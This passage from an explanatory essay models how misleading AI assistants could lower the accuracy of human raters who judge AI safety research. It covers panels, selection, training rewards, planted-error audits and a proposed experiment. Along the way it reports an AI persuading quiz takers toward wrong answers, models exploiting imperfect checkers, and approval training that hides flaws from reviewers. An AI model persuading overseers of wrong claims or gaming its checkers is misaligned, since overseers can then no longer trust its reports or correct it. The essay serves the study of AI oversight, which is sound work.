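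The two groups of teams mostly worked on different questions, so one group may have had easier topics. But people and the model scored the same proposals, so topic alone doesn't easily explain why only the model preferred the AI-assisted ones. Chen and colleagues also found that a model can give scores close to people's while disagreeing about which proposal is best, and a developer who checked only the average scores could miss that disagreement.

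### Planted errors and AI help in peer review

Peer reviewers, the researchers who advise journals and conferences on whether to publish a paper, do a job similar to the rater's, and they often disagree. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers' agreement averaged 0.17 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Planting errors in papers tests whether reviewers miss mistakes more directly than measuring disagreement does, since two reviewers can notice the same flaw and weigh it differently. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* papers containing nine deliberate major errors. On the first paper, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average, and training made little difference. They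 were judging medical research for a medical journal, without misleading advice from an AI assistant. A junior rater in an unfamiliar field would probably detect fewer errors even without such advice.

In a randomized trial reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues (2025) offered reviewers AI feedback on more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The system pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Researchers who compared the two versions without knowing which was which found the revised reviews more informative.

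That is a real benefit, but the system helped people write reviews more than it helped them judge whether a paper was sound. A review can become clearer and more specific while its conclusion stays wrong. Reviewers also received only feedback that had passed a quality filter, so the trial offers little evidence about what bad advice would do.

None of these studies of research ratings or peer review gave people AI advice about a research claim and varied whether the advice was right, so they can't show how often a junior rater would accept the assistant's defence of the weak control. The experiments that varied the accuracy of advice used quizzes, stories, fact-checks and other tasks with known answers.

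### What research raters can do that quiz takers can't

These comparisons plausibly make research raters look worse than they would be at work, because many of the people in the studies had little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that was too little for a considered opinion. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, which is ten minutes each. A rater with a whole day, access to the literature and a colleague who knows the field could do much better.

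More time helps most when the rater also has something to examine. The AI judge that graded the 135 follow-up papers had the code, the logs and a list of specific things to check. It took about 28 minutes per paper on average, while an agent took more than 14 hours to produce one. Checking whether a number in a paper matches the log is much easier than deciding whether the paper is good science, and a junior rater could do much of that checking. But the rater would need to know which checks matter, and in that study the scientists had supplied the conditions to check.

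Some claims can also be checked by rerunning the experiment, which changes the rater's task much more. In the example, someone can train the second copy of the model on ordinary conversations and see whether its deception rate falls to 12%, so the rater doesn't have to decide whether the assistant's defence of the control is convincing. A coding agent could probably do most of the work. The rater would then get an answer fairly quickly, as with a quiz question.

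AI systems themselves do well under these conditions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided what to try, a separate coding agent ran the experiments, and the results were scored. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt.

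By contrast, models perform near chance when judging safety proposals. This may be partly because experiments correct bad hunches, whereas a model judging a proposal never learns how the project would have turned out. The two tests may also measure different things, since a model can fail to predict which proposal ten researchers prefer and still be right about which one would work. The low scores are therefore good evidence that models don't share those researchers' judgment, but weaker evidence that the models' own judgment is bad.

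Rerunning has limits as well. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) distinguishes safety tasks with a numerical result that anyone can check, such as how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, from questions that are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

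The claim about deception raises both kinds of question. A new control could show whether admissions of ignorance lowered the deception rate on this test, but not whether the model had become more honest or had merely learned what the test rewards, nor what would happen in a more capable model. The rater also has to realise that the control is worth running, and is less likely to ask for it if an assistant has just explained why the original comparison is sufficient.

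## How much accuracy could research raters lose to misleading assistance?

Depending on the assumptions, AI assistance could raise a research rater's average accuracy by eight percentage points or lower it by nine. On claims where the assistant is wrong, the loss could range from one point to 53. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because the data on how people respond to advice come from people judging scans and answering quizzes, not rating research.

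### Three cases

The accuracy formula uses how often the assistant is right (*q*), how often raters are right when the assistant is right (*r*), and how often raters are right when it is wrong (*w*).

For research, *q* varies a lot with the question. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and had a model plant one flaw in a copy of each, changing about 2% of the text in the median case. About a fifth of the flaws were confounded comparisons, in which something besides the method under test also changes. The best AI models picked the sound design 86% to 88% of the time, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 66% of the time. On the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues used, most models were close to 50%.

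A favourable *r* and *w* come from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. Novices with AI help during diagnosis departed from the AI's classification on 23% of the scans it got right and 67% of those it got wrong. There were only two possible diagnoses, so *r* was 0.77 and *w* was 0.67. Novices without AI were right 68% of the time.

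The middle case uses the paid quiz takers whom Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, about 89% of unsure people who received no feedback switched to the assistant's answer, whether it was true or false. The unfavourable case applies that rate to a rater who is right 60% of the time alone and keeps any answer the assistant agrees with. The rater's accuracy is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.89, or about 0.96, when the assistant is right (*r*), and 0.60 × 0.11, or about 0.07, when it is wrong (*w*).

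| Raters | Right alone | *r* | *w* | Change where the assistant is wrong | Overall change, *q* = 0.87 | Overall change, *q* = 0.66 | Overall change, *q* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective (lung scans) | 68% | 77% | 67% | −1 | +8 | +6 | +4 |
| Partly persuaded (paid quiz) | 70% | 82% | 55% | −15 | +9 | +3 | −1 |
| Deferential (unsure, no feedback) | 60% | 96% | 7% | −53 | +24 | +5 | −9 |

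In the favourable case, selective raters use the strongest assistant and gain 8 points of accuracy. In the middle case, partly persuaded raters use an assistant that is right 66% of the time and gain 3 points. In the unfavourable case, deferential raters use an assistant that is no better than chance and lose 9 points.

The assistant's accuracy matters most when raters can't judge its advice. Between the last column and the 0.87 column, the result moves by 33 points for deferential raters but only 4 for selective ones. If an assistant wins over a share *s* of the people it disagrees with, whether it is right or wrong, and raters alone are right a share *b* of the time on both kinds of claim, the overall change is

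*s*(*q* − *b*)

So completely indiscriminate raters lose accuracy on average only when the assistant is less accurate than they are.

The loss also has an upper limit. Raters can lose no more correct answers to wrong advice than they would have given without it, which is (1 − *q*)*b*. If raters are right 60% of the time alone, they can lose at most about 8 correct answers in every 100 when the assistant is right on 87% of claims, and 30 when it is right on half.

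None of these rates was measured on research. The lung-scan AI highlighted a nodule and listed its measurements, so novices could look at the same spot, but an AI can't highlight an experiment that is missing from a paper. He and colleagues also don't report unaided accuracy on the scans the AI got wrong, so the one-point loss is based on average unaided accuracy across all scans. The quiz takers knew their partner might mislead them, and a rater using a trusted tool may be less guarded. The students in the last row had no money at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance experiments, found that most of them recruited novices and about a third used simulated AI.

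The figures for *q* are also uncertain. The models in *Tampered ML* were given the sound and flawed designs side by side, while a rater's assistant usually gets one paper. On the other hand, Ebadian and colleagues had removed the items that were easy for several models.

### Why a panel may not help

Five raters who are each right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority about 68% of the time, if their errors are independent. Suppose instead that all five read the same wrong advice and each is right only 25% of the time. Then the majority is right about 10% of the time. With *p* as each rater's chance of being right, both figures come from

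*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

The formula assumes that, once the claim and the advice are fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Applying it separately to claims with right and wrong advice gives these results for the three cases:

| Case | One rater, alone → assisted | Five raters, alone → same assistant | Five raters, five independent assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
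| Favourable | 68% → 76% | 81% → 90% | 91% |
| Middle | 70% → 73% | 84% → 84% | 88% |
| Unfavourable | 60% → 51% | 68% → 50% | 52% |

In the middle case, assistance that makes each rater more accurate does not make the panel more accurate. In the unfavourable case, the panel loses twice as much accuracy as a single rater does.

Adding more raters doesn't solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared influence leaves its members less than 50% likely to be right. If raters defer to the assistant, those cases are the claims the assistant gets wrong, so the panel's accuracy approaches the assistant's.

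Giving each rater a different assistant helps only if the assistants make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The standard formula for the number of independent votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. The "errors" were disagreements with the majority of 100 people, so some may have been reasonable readings. Still, the last column of the table is probably too optimistic for assistants on the market today.

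Leaving some raters unassisted is more promising. If all five raters are misled and each is right 25% of the time, the majority is right 10% of the time. If two of the five work without assistance and are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time. With three unassisted, that rises to 42%. Accuracy is still poor in both cases, but the developer can also use disagreement between assisted and unassisted raters to identify claims that need an expert.

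Unassisted people also share mistakes. He and colleagues grouped their novices into committees of three. Unaided committees were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 points less often than if their members' errors had been independent. AI help during diagnosis cut this shortfall to 2.3 points, so a good assistant can reduce shared misconceptions.

Keeping human and AI judgments separate can also reduce accuracy when the AI is wrong. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. The separate procedure was 4.45 points more accurate overall, but 11.9 points less accurate where the AI was wrong, because the AI's answer counted as a vote and the tie-breaker often made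 the same mistake. People who received advice in these datasets mostly stuck to their own answers, even when the advice was right. That is some reason to doubt the unfavourable case, although the AI advisers mostly gave a label or a probability and could not respond to objections.

### What selection keeps

A developer who generates many research claims and keeps the best-rated ones will keep an unusual share of the convincing mistakes. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims:

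- 600 are sound, and an assisted rater approves 80% of them
- 360 have visible flaws, and a rater approves 20% of them
- 40 have convincing flaws, and a rater approves 90% of them

The developer keeps only the claims that every rater approves. The next table treats the raters as independent within each group of claims.

| Raters who must all approve | Claims kept | Share of kept claims that are flawed | Share of those flaws that are convincing |
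|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 588 | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 339 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 78 | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 12 | 41% | nearly 100% |

Selection at first cuts the share of flawed claims from 40% to 9%. By then, nearly all the remaining flaws are ones that raters tend to miss, and stricter selection raises the flawed share again because raters approve convincing flaws more readily than sound work. If they approved both equally often, the flawed share would settle at about 6%. The rise therefore depends on the assumption that flawed work can look better than sound work, which seems plausible for research because an honest paper discusses its own weaknesses.

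In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this argument about AI systems that do safety research. They argue that training a system for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI-written studies may share assumptions and blind spots, so agreement among many of them could be weaker evidence than it looks. The paper does not measure either effect.

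Even random checking errors can sharply reduce accuracy when right answers are rare. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a small model answer each school maths problem 32 times and used a checker to choose one answer. With a perfect checker, the chosen answer was right for 77.2% of problems. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts lowered this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%, not far above the 20.9% from picking an answer at random. Accuracy falls because wrong answers can far outnumber right ones. If only one of 32 answers is right, a checker that errs 10% of the time passes about three wrong answers for every right one.

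### When a false approval costs more than a false rejection

Ratings used as training rewards change what the model produces next. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. If an assistant reliably persuades raters to accept papers with weak controls, the model being trained can learn that weak controls are acceptable. Flaws that were rare when the developer measured the error rate may then become common.

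How much a rating error harms training depends on whether the model being trained can learn to trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on training with imperfect checkers, concludes that exploitable false approvals make learning stall or collapse, while random errors mostly delay it. A low initial error rate doesn't guarantee that training will go well. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker wrongly accepted numerical answers that were close to the correct value. When it accepted such answers only on one side of that value, it made fewer false approvals at the start, but training went worse.

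When errors are random, false approvals and false rejections can have nearly the same effect on training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write code while corrupting its rewards. The model's best score was 0.878 when the checker approved 50% of bad programs and rejected 5% of good ones, and 0.896 with those rates reversed. With both rates at 5%, it was 0.892. Most of these results come from single training runs, and the researchers say they don't show that one kind of error is generally preferable. Misleading assistance is more worrying because the errors it causes follow a pattern.

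False rejections can do more harm than false approvals when raters systematically reject good work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes maths checkers that mark valid answers wrong because of how the model wrote them, which leaves the model with too little to learn from. Raters who distrust every unfamiliar method could reject original research in the same way. False rejections also do more harm when good ideas are rare and someone will test every approved one. If one proposal in fifty is valuable, a false rejection may lose the only good idea in the batch, whereas a false approval wastes one test.

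When false approvals do more harm than false rejections, a developer can require more than a bare majority. If each of five misled raters approves a flawed claim 75% of the time, a majority approves it 90% of the time, but four or more approve it only 63% of the time. The stricter rule also rejects more sound work. If each rater approves a sound claim 82% of the time, its chance of passing falls from 96% to 78%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested this idea on 174,384 votes by 28 models. Compared with majority voting, choosing a threshold based on the harm from each type of error reduced losses by about 13% when errors were treated as independent and about 16% when shared errors were taken into account.

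### Putting a limit on the loss

Planting errors in papers shows how often assisted raters approve flawed work. If they approve none of 60 planted flaws, the developer can be 95% confident that they would approve fewer than about 5% of similar flaws.

Choosing which flaws to plant in an audit is difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A missing control is also an omission, so an audit that plants only wrong numbers and false statements could give reassuring results without testing for the problem that matters. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything would do well on this test.

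Planted errors should also vary in severity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted about 180 errors in machine learning papers and a similar number in astrophysics papers. Nearly every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The strongest caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two open models built for reviewing machine learning papers caught less than 3% of errors even in that field.

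Auditors of AI-produced research need more than the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test by Luo and colleagues in which audits were right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with records of how the system did the work.

Planted errors can't show how many real flaws get through, because real flaws may be harder to see, particularly after selection. Estimating that number requires experts to examine a random sample of the claims that raters approved. If they find flaws in 5 of 100, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. But experts miss flaws too, and if they notice only half, the sample contains about 10 rather than 5. Rerunning the key experiment gives a better answer where it is feasible.

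Letting raters abstain limits the loss of accuracy only when they know they are unsure. It seemed to help a little in the two-turn debates, but it would do little for raters if an assistant has made them confident in a wrong answer. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on it without the other two checks.

### An experiment that would measure it

A direct test would give people research claims with known answers and vary only the help they receive. The raters would be junior researchers working outside their own specialty, randomly assigned to one of three arms:

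- no assistant
- an assistant that gives a verdict and defends it in conversation
- the same assistant, limited to quoting relevant passages from the paper, code and logs

All raters would have the same files and the same amount of time, and none would learn the right answers until the end. For each claim, they would say whether the experiment supports it, how confident they are, and whether they would rather abstain. Raters who would rather abstain would still give a best guess, so that abstentions could not hide a change in accuracy.

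The test needs about 300 claims. The researchers would run the assistant on a larger pool and choose 100 claims it gets wrong and 200 it gets right, with equal numbers of sound and flawed claims in each group. This lets them test misleading assistance without instructing the assistant to give wrong answers, and they can later weight the results to match its normal accuracy. Some flaws should be omissions, and some claims should come from experiments that somebody has already rerun.

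*Tampered ML* could supply part of the pool, but experts would have to check every claim on which the assistant seemed to be wrong. A model that is right 87% of the time would make about 240 apparent mistakes on the paper's 1,858 pairs. But Ebadian and colleagues estimate from a human check that only 86% of the items are valid. If the model guessed on the roughly 260 invalid ones, they would account for about 130 of its 240 mistakes. Without the expert check, the experiment would count raters as misled when they had correctly followed good advice.

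The main result would be the difference in accuracy between the first two arms on claims the assistant gets wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor target because gains and losses cancel out. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting the 0.4-point overall gain it observed.

Each rater would judge 24 claims, 8 of which the assistant gets wrong. About 120 raters per arm, or 360 in all, would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% on those 8 claims four times out of five. This calculation assumes a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same rater, and an effect that varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting a fall of 15 points, like the one Claude caused among quiz takers, would take only about 40 raters per arm. At 15 minutes a claim, the study with 360 raters would take about 2,200 hours of their time.

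The researchers could use the same data to test whether raters on a panel make errors independently. From the finished ratings, they could draw random groups of five, some assisted, some unassisted and some mixed, and compare how often the majorities are wrong with how often they would be wrong if the errors were independent.
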